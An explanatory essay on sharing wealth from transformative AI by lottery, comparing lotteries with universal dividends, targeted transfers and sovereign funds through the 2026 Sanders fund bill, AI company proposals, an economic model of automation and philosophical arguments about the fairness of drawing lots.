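# Sharing the gains from transformative AI by lottery

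## What would it mean to share AI gains by lottery?

A lottery for AI gains would distribute some of the wealth that artificial intelligence produces by random draw. Each person would have a chance of winning a large sum or a valuable asset. Other schemes would pay everyone a small equal amount or send the money to people in need. Public bodies already use draws to allocate some scarce things, including visas and places at popular schools, but hardly anyone has proposed one for AI wealth. The main reason to consider a lottery is that even a very large sum, split equally across a country, can come to a modest payment each. A draw is one way to give some people enough to buy a house or start a business.

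Sharing AI gains by lottery matters mostly if AI produces wealth on an unusual scale. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a similar definition in 2016. A windfall is profit or wealth from AI far beyond what a firm could earn without such a breakthrough. The word comes from *The Windfall Clause* (2020), in which the AI governance research group GovAI proposed that firms commit in advance to donating a significant part of any such profits.

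### Why the gains may go to a few owners

People get income mainly from working and from owning things such as shares, land, buildings and machines. Economists call the part of national income that goes to workers the labour share. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) sets out a simple model of how AI could change it. Production in the model needs both physical capital, which includes computer chips and robots, and cognitive work to direct that capital. Neither can replace the other. People and AI both supply the cognitive work, and the effect on the labour share depends on whether AI helps people do it or can do it without them.

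If AI remains a tool, or takes over some essential tasks while others still need a person, human work stays scarce. Owners of AI software take a growing share of income for a while, then that share shrinks and wages settle at a stable part of the total. Inequality rises and later falls back.

The outcome is different if AI can do every essential task, which is the stricter meaning that Growiec and colleagues give to "transformative". Software can run on as many chips as exist, so cognitive work becomes abundant and the chips and robots become the bottleneck. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, and so does the share that goes to AI software, because software is by then too plentiful to earn much. In the limit, the owners of physical capital, such as data centres and robots, receive all income.

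This raises inequality because people own capital far more unevenly than they own the ability to work. Everyone has one brain, as Growiec and colleagues put it, while a fortune can grow without limit and pass to heirs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for holdings of publicly traded shares. Ownership of AI is even more concentrated. Training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of firms can do it, and a firm that is ahead can spread its software across the available hardware almost at once. Inequality could therefore rise above its long-run level in the early years, before chips and robots become the main bottleneck.

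The model is deliberately simple and gives no dates. Growiec and colleagues assume that each ingredient earns roughly what it contributes, that ownership of each ingredient stays as unequal as it is now, and that people keep control of the AI and of their property. In the model, only full automation produces the extreme and lasting concentration, so the case for sharing gains on a very large scale depends heavily on how likely one thinks full automation is. Weaker forms of automation can still widen the gap. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites 2022 work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo showing that automation can increase wealth inequality as owners of capital take a larger share of the gains.

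AI may also widen the income gap between countries. If foreigners own most of the chips and AI used in a country, the income from them goes abroad and the government has less to share out. Korinek and Stiglitz have warned that AI could undo the growth strategy of poorer countries that compete on cheap labour. Any scheme that promises "everyone" a share therefore has to specify which countries' people that includes.

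### Holding the wealth and paying it out

Of the four instruments compared here, the lottery is by far the least discussed. A universal dividend is the same regular payment to every member of a population, rich or poor. Universal basic income is the best-known version. A targeted transfer goes only to people who meet a test, usually of need or loss, such as households below an income line or workers who have lost their jobs to AI. A sovereign fund is a publicly owned pool of assets whose returns pay for dividends or public spending. A lottery pays entrants selected at random.

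A sovereign fund is a way of holding wealth, while dividends, targeted transfers and lotteries are ways of paying it out. People often discuss the fund as a rival to the other three, but every fund needs a payout rule, and the rule can be almost anything. Texas and New Mexico have had funds for decades and have spent the money mainly on education, according to Fortune (2026). Alaska's fund paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. A state could also distribute the money by need or by lot.

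How a government raises the money is a separate question, and much of the economic literature is about it, covering taxes on capital, chips, robots, land, energy and consumption. Growiec and colleagues point out that an equal payment by itself leaves the dollar gaps between people unchanged. The tax that funds the payment narrows those gaps when it falls on the people who own the most. A lottery funded by the same tax would narrow the same gaps at the top, but it would also open new ones between the winners and everyone else.

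### The example: $350 billion a year

A bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 provides figures for the comparison. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a $7 trillion fund with a 5% annual dividend, which comes to $350 billion a year. The Center Square, a news service, calculated an equal share of about $1,045 per person, which implies a population of about 335 million.

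If the same $350 billion were paid out as prizes of $1 million, there would be 350,000 winners a year. With one ticket per person, the chance of winning would be about 1 in 957. Over fifty annual draws, the chance of winning at least once would be 1 − (1 − 1/957)^50, or about 5%. The other 95% of people would receive nothing, while under the dividend each of them would have collected about $52,000 over the same fifty years, before interest.

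A million dollars is an arbitrary prize, and the picture changes a good deal with smaller ones.

| Prize | Winners each year | Chance in one year | Chance of at least one win in fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,045 (the dividend) | 335 million | certain | certain |
| $10,000 | 35 million | about 1 in 10 | over 99% |
| $100,000 | 3.5 million | about 1 in 96 | about 41% |
| $1 million | 350,000 | about 1 in 957 | about 5% |

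In every row, the prize multiplied by the yearly chance of winning is $1,045. Statisticians call this product the expected value, the average a person would receive per draw if the draw ran a great many times. An equal dividend is a lottery in which everybody wins. The lower rows keep the same average but make the payouts increasingly unequal.

The example counts children as entrants, ignores running costs and any tax on prizes, and holds the pot at $350 billion for fifty years. The $7 trillion is Sanders' estimate at mid-2026 share prices, and a tax that took half the stock of the largest AI companies could push those prices down. If the fund lost half its value, the dividend would fall to about $520, and a lottery's organisers could halve either the prize or the number of winners. The example also leaves out the part of the money that the bill would spend on services such as health care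 and housing.

### Kinds of lottery

The draw in the example is a uniform lottery, in which every entrant has the same chance. In a weighted lottery some entrants have better chances, for instance because their claims on the money are stronger. Suppose a tenth of the population has lost its livelihood to automation, and each of those people gets five tickets while everyone else gets one. There are now 469 million tickets for the same 350,000 prizes. A displaced worker's chance rises to about 1 in 268, and everyone else's falls from 1 in 957 to about 1 in 1,340. Displaced workers now have expected winnings of about $3,730 a year each, against $746 for everyone else, but none of them is guaranteed a prize.

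The weights in a lottery can be zero for some people. If people above a certain income get no tickets, the scheme is both a lottery and a targeted transfer. Administrators may combine the two when a programme has more eligible applicants than it can fund.

Prizes can also be assets, such as a house, a block of shares in AI companies, or a licence to use a scarce resource. A winner of shares takes on the risk that their price will fall, and gains any votes attached to them, which a public fund would otherwise cast. Whether shares spread ownership for long depends on whether winners may sell them. Growiec and colleagues make a similar point about universal basic capital, a proposal to give everyone a stake in productive assets instead of an income. They argue that its effect on inequality would collapse unless the rules stopped people from transferring or accumulating the stakes. If lottery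 winners quickly sold their AI shares to existing investors, they would have cash, but the ownership of AI would be about as narrow as before.

Lotteries also differ in what happens to the people who lose. In the example so far, the draw replaces the dividend, and a loser gets nothing that year and perhaps nothing ever. A draw can instead decide only the order in which people are paid, so that everyone eventually receives the same sum. The odds in the table also give the number of years this would take. With grants of $10,000, the fund would reach the whole population in just under ten years. With grants of $100,000 it would need about 96 years, longer than most people live, and with $1 million about 957. A promise that everyone will get a turn is therefore believable only for modest grants, unless the fund grows enormously. Where the promise is believable, someone who loses this year's draw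 has a much weaker complaint than someone who has lost for good.

### What people have actually proposed

The current debate is almost entirely about dividends and funds. The survey by Growiec and colleagues covers basic income, universal basic capital, permits for building chips and robots, and many taxes. Its closing table compares six policies, none of which distributes anything by chance. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* gives a similar list from Anton Korinek, an economist who works on AI: taxes on robots, chips and AI usage, sovereign funds, windfall clauses and alternative transfer systems.

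Politicians and company heads have considered similar ideas. The Center Square's account of the Sanders bill lists it alongside OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund, a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic for a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies, and Elon Musk's proposal for a "universal high income" paid by federal cheque. In May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, directed state agencies to study whether residents should own stakes in companies or in funds that earn money from AI. International proposals are similar too; for example, Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* calls for a global dividend system. Divided among the world's roughly eight billion people, the $350 billion in the example would come to a little over $40 each.

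Even very speculative plans pay income in equal shares. *AI 2040* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about how governments might handle AI well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the scenario's main text includes a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later. Something closer to a lottery appears only in the epilogue, where people hold tickets for parts of space.

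No country has run an AI lottery, so the evidence has to come from other draws. Researchers have followed winners of ordinary lotteries, compared recipients of cash grants with people who missed out by chance, and recorded how applicants try to cheat when a draw decides something valuable. These cases are an imperfect guide to the example, partly because players of an ordinary lottery choose to buy a ticket, whereas here everyone would hold one by right. The example would also create 350,000 new millionaires every year, enough to affect house prices, wages and politics in ways that no study of a few thousand winners could detect.

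## How would dividends, targeted payments and public funds share the same gains?

Most current plans for sharing AI wealth combine a public fund with some form of payment. They differ in where the money comes from, who owns the assets, who receives the payments and who decides. The most detailed is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the Sanders bill before the U.S. Senate that the $350 billion example is based on. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have published less detailed ideas, and the AI 2040 scenario describes a dividend that governments fund by selling permits.

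| Plan | Source of the money | Owner of the assets | Recipients | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | A tax that large AI companies pay in shares | A federal fund | Everyone, through payments and services | A commission votes the shares; Congress sets the payouts |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Left open; later talks concerned donated shares | A public fund | Every citizen | Left open |
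| Anthropic's framework | Government budgets, with new taxes if unemployment becomes extreme | Mostly private owners | Displaced workers first, perhaps everyone later | Government, guided mainly by the unemployment rate |
| AI 2040 | Sale of permits to build robots and computing power | Private companies | Every citizen | Governments that agree on a cap |

### The Sanders bill

The bill would tax any company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. AI business includes data centres, chips and advanced robotics, as well as models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The company would pay by issuing new shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but someone who had owned 10% of the company would own 5%.

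Several clauses protect the public's half. The tax applies again whenever the company issues more shares, including to its own staff. A company with several classes of share must hand over the same mix of them, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes. A firm with both AI and other businesses must separate them within 90 days, and the tax then falls on the AI part. A company that moved its legal home abroad would still owe the tax if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States.

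A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The President would appoint the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two chambers of Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could hold a financial interest in a large AI company. The commission would vote the public's shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

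The bill sets the annual payout at 5% of the fund's average market value over the year, less running costs. It only authorises this spending, so Congress would still have to vote for it every year. It lists direct payments alongside health care, education and housing, and leaves Congress to divide the money between them. Sanders describes an equal payment of about $1,000 per person, but the bill does not require equal payments. A later Congress could favour poorer households, or choose recipients by lottery, without changing how the fund raises or invests its money.

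The source of the cash is less clear. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. If they reinvested their earnings instead, the fund could be worth $7 trillion and have almost nothing to distribute.

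Roll Call judged in June 2026 that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Companies or their shareholders may also challenge its constitutionality in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

### Voluntary shares and the companies' own plans

The Windfall Clause of 2020 was an earlier attempt to get firms to share voluntarily. A firm that signed would owe nothing unless it made extraordinary profits, so signing cost little while nobody knew which firm would get rich. The idea still appears on lists of policy options. The offers AI companies have discussed in 2026 instead involve giving the US government shares now, which have a market value before any windfall arrives.

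In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in which every citizen would have a stake. The fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to decide together how to provide the initial money. It calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI also concedes that the gains may concentrate in a few firms like itself, The Decoder reported.

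In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Under the Sanders bill's 5% payout rule, that stake would yield about $2.1 billion a year, or a little over $6 per American. It would take more than 160 such stakes to match the $1,045 dividend. Even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, the example in Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), would be worth $60 billion and yield about $9 per person under the same rule.

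A gift avoids the legal fight that a compulsory tax would start, but the donor chooses its size and may want something in return. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might be seeking the government's goodwill or contracts. A stake also does not guarantee a dividend. The US government made 30 investment deals in strategic industries between January 2025 and July 2026, worth $27 billion in total. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), Patrick Schena, who studies sovereign funds at Tufts University, points out that the income goes back to the government with no particular use attached. He found no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people harmed by AI.

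Another option is to give shares to individuals. Officials have discussed putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for American children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Private donors have already begun to contribute, including SpaceX's second-in-command, Gwynne Shotwell, who gave $325 million of the company's stock (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Trump cheers Gwynne Shotwell*). Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts* reports that the investor Brad Gerstner expects more than $100 billion in further private commitments within a year. Divided evenly among the roughly 73 million Americans under 18, $100 billion would be a one-time sum of about $1,400 per child.

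Anthropic's framework of June 2026, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, starts with targeted transfers and sets out what the government should do at three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, it recommends training grants and wage insurance, which makes up part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. It would also let more people hold government-backed investment accounts, and let those accounts hold AI shares. At 10%, it prioritises larger unemployment benefits, with extra help for badly hit industries and for basic needs. It includes basic income, sovereign funds and shared equity only at the third level, "unprecedented" unemployment beyond 10%, where Anthropic says it is less certain about the right policies. The US rate was 4.3% when the framework appeared, according to Fortune.

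The findings at the start of the Sanders bill overstate Anthropic's position by naming it among the industry leaders who have proposed a sovereign fund. The bill quotes Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a survey of nine groups of ideas that the company wrote did not necessarily represent its own views. The same survey includes a programme that Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined for workers who lose their jobs to automation. It could start at about $700 million a year, one five-hundredth of the $350 billion in the example, and grow or shrink with the number of job losses.

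### Permits in AI 2040

The citizen's dividend in AI 2040 is much larger, and it depends on an international agreement. As Growiec and colleagues describe the plan, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the total number of robots and the amount of computing power. Companies bid for permits to build under the cap and can trade them. The state then shares the revenue equally among its citizens.

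Economically, the scheme is close to a tax on chips and robots that pays for a basic income. Private companies still own the machines, and the public receives part of their earnings. The advantage over an ordinary tax is that a company has to pay before it builds, inside a zone that inspectors watch closely, so it has less chance to hide profits or move them abroad. The weakness is that governments must agree on a cap and enforce it. A country that stayed outside could build without permits and attract the industry.

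### Which policies lower inequality lastingly

Growiec and colleagues compare these approaches using their model of automation. Suppose the economy is fully automated and all income comes from capital. One person's assets earn $1 million a year and another person owns no assets. If the government taxes all capital income at 50% and divides the revenue equally, the gap between their incomes falls from $1 million to $500,000. A tax of 80% would cut it to $200,000. The gap shrinks in proportion to the tax rate for as long as the government can collect the tax.

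How much a tax reduces inequality depends heavily on what it taxes. A token tax is a charge on AI use, named after the small units of text that AI models process. Growiec and colleagues find that it may reduce inequality more than a capital tax at first, because few people own AI software. Its effect fades as software's share of income shrinks, while a tax on physical capital continues to reduce inequality. A consumption tax that funds equal payments also reduces inequality, but by less, because it falls on everyone's spending instead of on the most concentrated incomes.

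The survey favours two policies for a fully automated economy. One is basic income funded by capital taxes, which has to grow with capital income because a fixed payment would soon be trivial in a fast-growing economy. Owners of capital would have a reason to lobby for slower increases. The other is universal basic capital, which gives each person a stake that grows with the economy. It is the only policy in the comparison that changes who owns the capital. The results leave out the costs of the transition, during which owners might move their capital abroad or invest less. The survey notes that both policies would work better if countries acted together.

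The Sanders bill has features of both. It would give the public a half stake in the makers of chips, data centres and robots, where income ends up in the model. But citizens would hold no shares personally, so the payments would last only as long as Congress kept approving them.

### How much control citizens get

Whether people can rely on such payments is the subject of Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, published by the research group Epoch AI. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means here AI and robots that could do most people's jobs. Trammell and Ho put the proposals in order of how much control over capital each gives to citizens:

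1. Philanthropy gives them none, since owners simply choose to be generous.
2. Basic income gives them a little, because they can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies.
3. A sovereign fund gives them more. The state votes as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad.
4. Universal basic capital lets citizens vote their own shares and collect their own dividends.
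5. At the far end, each citizen would also hold a switch that could shut down some of the machines.

The fifth step would imitate a strike. Workers have some power today because they can stop working, but they would lose it if robots did all the work. On this view, a basic income is fragile because it depends on governments continuing to support people whose work is no longer needed. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people who do little paid work, and those payments have survived.

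A restricted block of shares also gives its owner less choice than a basic income, which can be spent on shares, rent or a holiday. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might still prefer to hand out capital. People may save too little, widespread ownership may protect everyone from the political power of a few owners, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

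A lottery is hard to place in this order. Winners of a large cash prize could buy capital and the votes that come with it, but losers would have no more control than before. If the main danger is that a few owners come to dominate politics, creating 350,000 new millionaires a year would help somewhat, but less than giving every adult a vote.

### Payout rules in Alaska and Norway

Alaska has saved oil revenue in its Permanent Fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund now holds $91 billion, according to Schena. The Sanders bill's 5% rule would release about $4.6 billion a year from a fund of that size, or roughly $6,100 for each of Alaska's 740,000 or so residents. The actual dividend for 2026 is $1,200. Much of the difference is political, because the fund also helps pay for the state budget and the dividend competes with other state spending.

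The amount also varies widely from year to year. The findings in the Sanders bill list dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. A household that relied on the 2022 payment would have received 60% less in 2023.

A lottery paid from the same fund would face the same pressure, and might be easier to cut. Every resident notices when legislators cut a dividend by 60%, but nobody can tell whether they would have won one of the prizes removed by an equal cut to a lottery.

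Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue, and the fund now holds well over $2 trillion, according to Prospect. That is more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but the money goes to public services rather than to individuals as cheques. To protect the fund's value for later generations, a fiscal guideline limits spending from the fund, on average over time, to its expected return after inflation, currently estimated at 3%. How much each Norwegian benefits depends on which services the government funds and how much that person uses them.

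### Objections and replies

The usual objection to a universal dividend is its cost. The $350 billion in the example would give each person $1,045, which nobody could live on. Paying 335 million people $1,000 a month would take about $4 trillion a year, and a fund with a 5% annual payout would need to hold $80 trillion to cover that. Supporters reply that a fully automated economy would be far larger and that most of its income would go to capital, which governments can tax. That argument is much weaker if AI automates only some jobs. Growiec and colleagues report that experiments with basic income have generally found small effects on work, so there is less support for the common fear that people would stop working.

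Targeted transfers give each recipient more from the same budget. If a tenth of the population lost its livelihood to AI, $350 billion would provide about $10,450 a year for each person affected. But officials would have to identify those people, and existing targeted programmes miss some eligible people and pay some who are ineligible. Identifying people who lost work to AI would be harder still, because a layoff may have several causes. Anthropic's framework also acknowledges that pay and job security can decline while people stay employed, and unemployment benefits would not reach those workers. Wage insurance covers some of this gap, but only for workers who change jobs.

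A public fund loses value when share prices fall. The Congressional Research Service compares AI investment with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century and the dot-com boom, all of which ended in crashes. The Sanders bill averages the fund's value over twelve months, but this would soften a crash only briefly. If the fund lost half its value midway through a year, the dividend would be about $780 that year and $520 the next. Sanders' office replies that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but people who expected the payments would still receive less.

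A better argument for holding AI shares is that they should be worth most if AI replaces a great deal of human work, when people would most need the income, and least if AI disappoints and jobs are safe. Growiec and colleagues cite Korinek and Lockwood, who see universal basic capital as insurance of this kind. The insurance would fail if a collapse in AI shares set off a recession, because people would then lose jobs and dividends together. OpenAI's version would also invest outside the AI industry, giving up some of the insurance to reduce that risk.

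Critics of state ownership worry that officials would interfere too much, or that a government with a financial interest in AI firms would go easy on them, as Axios suggests. The Sanders bill is meant to let the public block company decisions, but it tries to address both worries. Its commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and could not coordinate the conduct of competing firms or use the fund to rescue a failing one. The government would still have an interest in high AI profits, because Congress would be spending them every year.

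Governments could instead try to make AI cheap. If many firms sold equally good AI, competition would push prices down towards costs, and customers would get the gains without any fund or payment. A state that owned half of each company would reduce its own revenue by encouraging this. But competition among AI developers does not make chips, land or energy plentiful, and their owners could still earn a great deal. Lower prices also help people in proportion to what they spend, so a worker who had lost all income to automation would gain very little.

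## When is drawing lots a fair way to divide something?

Philosophers who defend lotteries usually have in mind goods that people cannot share, such as a kidney or a place at a popular school. Someone has to go without, and drawing lots can seem fairer than letting an official choose or selling to the highest bidder. Money is easy to share, and the alternative to the million-dollar prizes in the example is a cheque for $1,045 to everyone. Only some of the arguments for lotteries still apply when the good can be shared.

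### One dose and two patients

The British philosopher John Broome gave the most influential account of when lotteries are fair. His *Selecting people randomly* (1984) asks when, if ever, fairness requires choosing between people at random, and argues that utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total good they do, cannot answer this adequately. *Fairness* (1990) sets out a fuller theory, which Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* reconstructs from both papers.

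In this theory, a claim is a reason to give a person a good because it is owed to them. A patient who needs medicine has a claim on the doctor who holds it. If the patient is also a surgeon who could save others, that is another good reason to provide the medicine, but it is not part of the patient's claim. Need alone does not always create a claim. In Piller's example, a cook needs an onion, but hardly anyone owes the cook one.

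Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two patients who need it equally. Half a dose cures nobody. Broome's reasoning then goes like this:

1. Being fair means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal satisfaction.
2. The doctor could satisfy both claims equally by giving the dose to neither patient. Fairness in Broome's sense concerns only how people fare relative to each other, so this would be perfectly fair.
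3. It would also waste a life-saving medicine. The good that the dose can do outweighs the loss of fairness, so the doctor should use it.
4. One patient must then get the dose and the other must not. The doctor can still treat them equally in one respect, by giving each the same chance.
5. Tossing a coin is therefore fairer than simply handing the dose to one of them, although it is less fair than an equal result would have been.

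Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects to the view that fairness is purely relative. On that view, a doctor who wasted the dose and let both patients die would have been entirely fair to them, which is hard to accept. Broome answers that claims create two separate demands, that people satisfy them and that people do so proportionally, and that only the second is about fairness. The doctor does wrong by ignoring the first.

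Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, discusses a rescuer who can save either one person or five others. Broome argues that tossing a coin would be fair, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing one because the greater good matters more.

If the doctor had $2,000 to give instead of the dose, each patient could get $1,000, which would satisfy both claims equally and waste nothing. The coin toss was a way to limit an unfairness that the doctor could not avoid, but the doctor can avoid it when dividing money. Likewise, if every American has an equal claim to the $350 billion, an equal dividend satisfies all the claims equally. A draw would give people equal prospects beforehand (ex ante equality) but very unequal holdings afterwards, even though equal holdings (ex post equality) were possible.

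Ben Saunders defends lotteries but treats them as second best, for goods that nobody can divide. In *The Equality of Lotteries* (2008), he starts from the view that the ideal division between two equal claimants is half each. He wrote the article after the English city of Brighton and Hove caused an outcry by allocating school places by lot, and he attributes the unease to people wanting the same good education for every child.

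Some goods that seem indivisible can be shared. Saunders points out that two people can use a parking space on alternate days. Two people can also hold an auction, in which the higher bidder keeps the good and pays the other for a half share. Saunders thinks this is fair for something like a casket that two people find washed up on a beach, but not for organs or school places, where the rich would outbid the poor for something that everyone has a right to. A data centre or a licence to build robots is more like the casket. A government that owned one could sell it and share out the money.

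Broome's theory still allows one defense of a cash lottery. If $1,045 did almost nothing for a household and $1 million transformed its life, the extra good might outweigh the lost fairness, as it does when the doctor refuses to waste the dose. This defense would need evidence about what large payments do. Equal chances would make the draw less unfair, but the reason for holding it would be the extra good.

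### Whether a chance is worth anything

Broome wrote that a lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", which suggests that losers come away with something, and philosophers have argued about the phrase ever since. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in a passage that Piller quotes, held that a lottery does divide an indivisible good. If there are G units of the good and P people entitled to it, each person receives a G/P chance of a unit. In the AI example, that is the 1 in 957 chance of a million dollars. Piller replies that after people split the chances of getting a cake, the whole cake is still there and goes to one person, whereas nothing is left over when they split the cake itself.

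David Wasserman, in *Let Them Eat Chances* (1996), is the main sceptic of the idea that a chance is itself a good. If an expectation is a good, Wasserman asked sarcastically, does it become more valuable the longer someone holds it? The lottery advocate Conall Boyle took the question seriously in *Strictly Eating Chances* (2017), a post on the lottery blog Equality by Lot. Boyle proposed drawing a quarter of a school's places each week for four weeks, so that more applicants could hope for longer and get used to the idea of missing out. Boyle also pointed to the millions of people who buy lottery tickets even though they should expect to lose money.

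People enjoy hoping, but a month of pleasant suspense is a poor substitute for the $1,045 someone has a claim to. Peter Stone, a political theorist who builds on Wasserman's work, raises another objection, summarised in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Luck of the Draw*. If chances made up for missing out on the good, the losers ought to get more of them than the winners. That is impossible because the organisers have to hand out the chances before anyone knows who has lost.

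In *From Choice to Chance?*, Tim Henning tests the idea that a chance in a lottery is a benefit in itself. He imagines that you are one of two castaways and only one can be saved. The rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is already written on a slip of paper, and you don't know whose name it is. As far as you know, you are 50% likely to survive either way, so you have no reason to give up anything for the coin toss. If the chance were a benefit in itself, you should sometimes prefer the coin even when you thought the slip slightly more likely to save you. Henning considers this absurd because it counts the same hope of survival twice.

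Henning concludes that lotteries are permissible but that nobody has shown them to be morally required, even between two people in equal danger. Saunders disagrees about the value of chances because almost everyone would rather have one than not. Henning accepts that people have this preference but thinks expected value explains it. A ticket is better than no ticket because it might win, and it has no further value once it has lost.

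Piller believes this dispute misses Broome's point. On Piller's reading, a coin toss partly meets the demand for equal treatment, though it does not partly cure the patient who loses. Equal chances could then matter even if a losing ticket were worthless, and the objections of Wasserman, Stone and Henning would not defeat Broome's case for tossing a coin between the two patients. This does little to support a lottery for money, because equal payments treat people equally in both the procedure and the result.

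### Keeping out bad reasons

Stone (2010), in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, argues that lotteries are valuable because they keep reasons out of a decision, so favouritism, prejudice and bribes cannot affect it. Stone calls this the sanitising effect. Other writers have defended lotteries because no reasons remain for choosing one option over another, because lotteries are fair, or because they give people better incentives. In Stone's view, all of these defences depend on the sanitising effect.

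An official with 350,000 grants of $1 million to give to 335 million people might favour relatives, voters in certain districts, or anyone who offered a share of the money. If a machine picks the winners and nobody can predict or alter its output, paying the official achieves nothing. But the draw also excludes good reasons for choosing someone, such as the recent loss of a home. Stone's rule is to use a lottery when the bad reasons it excludes matter more than the good ones.

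Stone's argument is a strong reason to prefer a draw to a corrupt official, but not to an equal dividend, which also gives the official nothing to decide because everyone on the list gets the same amount. Somebody could try to add false names to the list under either scheme, but a lottery machine could also be tampered with, and doing so could be worth a million dollars. The argument does apply when a programme has too little money for everyone who qualifies and an official would otherwise have to choose among them.

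Bias can also enter before the draw. Henning observes that a sexist judge will probably fail to see that a woman and a man have equal claims, and so will never toss a coin to decide between them. The equivalent in an AI lottery would be lobbying over who may enter, which jobs count as lost to automation, and how many extra tickets people get for a lost job. A uniform lottery, with one ticket for every resident, leaves the least to lobby over.

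An impartial procedure does not have to give people equal chances. Henning describes one that picks a random day of the year and saves whichever person has the next birthday. If one birthday falls a week before the other, one person is much more likely to be saved, but nobody running the procedure can use it to favour a friend whose birthday they do not know. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises Stone for treating impartiality and equal chances as one requirement, and notes that the philosopher Matt Cavanagh had already separated them and thought only impartiality mattered.

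Wasserman's article opens with the US draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970, in which the organisers seem to have mixed the lots badly, so that birth dates came out in clusters. Apparently nobody suspected that anyone had meant to help or harm a particular group. Those draws were fair if clean motives are enough, but not if people were owed equal chances. Organisers of a draw for AI money would be wise to meet both standards, because a loser cannot easily tell a badly mixed drum from a rigged one.

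Stone's wider theory of justice is also hard to reconcile with a cash lottery. In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, Stone (2009) requires that outcomes be efficient and fair, and that whoever allocates the good treat the claimants fairly. Efficiency rules out wasting a kidney to keep two patients equal. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this treats waste as unjust when it may only be foolish, and that leaving both patients without the kidney has a real moral advantage, equality, even though other reasons should override it. The disagreement hardly matters for $350 billion, because an equal payment is fair and leaves no money unspent.

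### When some claims are stronger

A worker who has lost a job to AI may have a stronger claim on the gains than someone whose salary has risen. For indivisible goods, Broome proposes a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance matches the strength of their claim. Broome imagines two equally needy people who each have a 50% chance of getting some food. If one became very slightly less needy, it would be strange for that person's chance to drop to zero.

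Brad Hooker, a critic whom Piller discusses, finds weighted lotteries implausible when one claim is much stronger than the other. If one person needs the medicine to save their life, another needs it to save a little finger, and a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, the weighted lottery gives the dying person a 999 in 1,000 chance. Hooker asks why anyone should accept even that small risk of death.

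Piller changes the example so that both people stand to gain the same thing. Two colleagues finish a job early and one of them can go home. A weighted draw seems reasonable if one has done slightly more of the work, but if one has done nearly all of it, a draw that sent the other home would be plainly unfair. Piller argues that Broome's theory also makes it fairer to satisfy the stronger claim outright when the gap is wide, because overriding a strong claim is much more unfair than overriding a weak one. Stone goes further and would always put the stronger claim first, using a draw only to break ties.

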